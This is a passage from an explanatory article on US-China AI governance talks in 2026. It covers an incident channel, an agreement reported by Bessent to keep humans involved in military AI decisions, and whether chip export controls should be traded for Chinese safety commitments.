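An incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to one of the "safety protocols" Wang asked for in 2024, but they did not describe it as a first step toward common rules. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 28 September a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Its spokesperson replied that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental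 dialogue* (2026).

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which is where Singer had advised them to start. Singer thinks they could discuss how to organize a red team, for example, but shouldn't reveal the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data, or pass on specialist knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm.

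A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he ranked this among the major achievements of Trump's trip. If he is right, the two countries have extended the Lima principle from nuclear weapons to all major military operations.

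So far the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to always keep AI under human control, but the report mentions no agreement on military operations. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

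Bessent's wording is also looser than the Lima statement's. A person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent did not define a "major" operation. If a general orders an air campaign and software picks the targets, a human has launched the operation, but the software may have made most of the decisions about whom to kill.

By early December, a search had found no report of the round of talks due in November, unless the Shenzhen meeting counts as that round. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

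### Trading chips for safety

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the export controls again. The new measures also cover chips in data centers outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the curbs could strain improving relations. The curbs are also relevant to an idea that has come up around the talks since Geneva, that Washington might relax its controls if Beijing promised stronger safety measures.

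Singer wants the United States to reject any such deal, as it did in 2024. He says little about why, but the main reasons are fairly clear. Once the chips were sold, Washington couldn't take them back if Beijing broke its promises, and it might not notice the breach because algorithms are hard to inspect. The chips would meanwhile have helped Chinese companies train stronger models, so a broken promise could leave the world in more danger than having no deal.

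Beijing may also want safety for its own sake. Singer mentions that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his own company's. If Chinese officials already have reason to worry about these risks, rewarding them for taking precautions would only encourage them to hold out for more.

The first argument for a trade is that Chinese officials left Geneva without the relief they wanted, so they had little reason to hurry back. The controls also make American talk of safety look self-serving. In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for treating civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services as threats.

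A deal on rented computing power would avoid one of the objections. If Chinese companies rented American chips in a third country, Washington could cut off their access when Beijing broke a promise, which it can't do with chips already in China. Washington would still have to detect the violation. The November curbs make even this kind of deal less likely, and Bessent welcomed the restrictions on remote access.

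Washington may also have less to offer than it once did. Bessent says the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under license is Nvidia's H200, and that they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own, though he believes it is many years behind. If Chinese companies pass up the chips they can already buy, only better ones are likely to tempt Beijing, and those are the ones Washington is most determined to withhold. However, Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September while the controls were still in force, so it evidently does not insist on chips in return for every step on safety.
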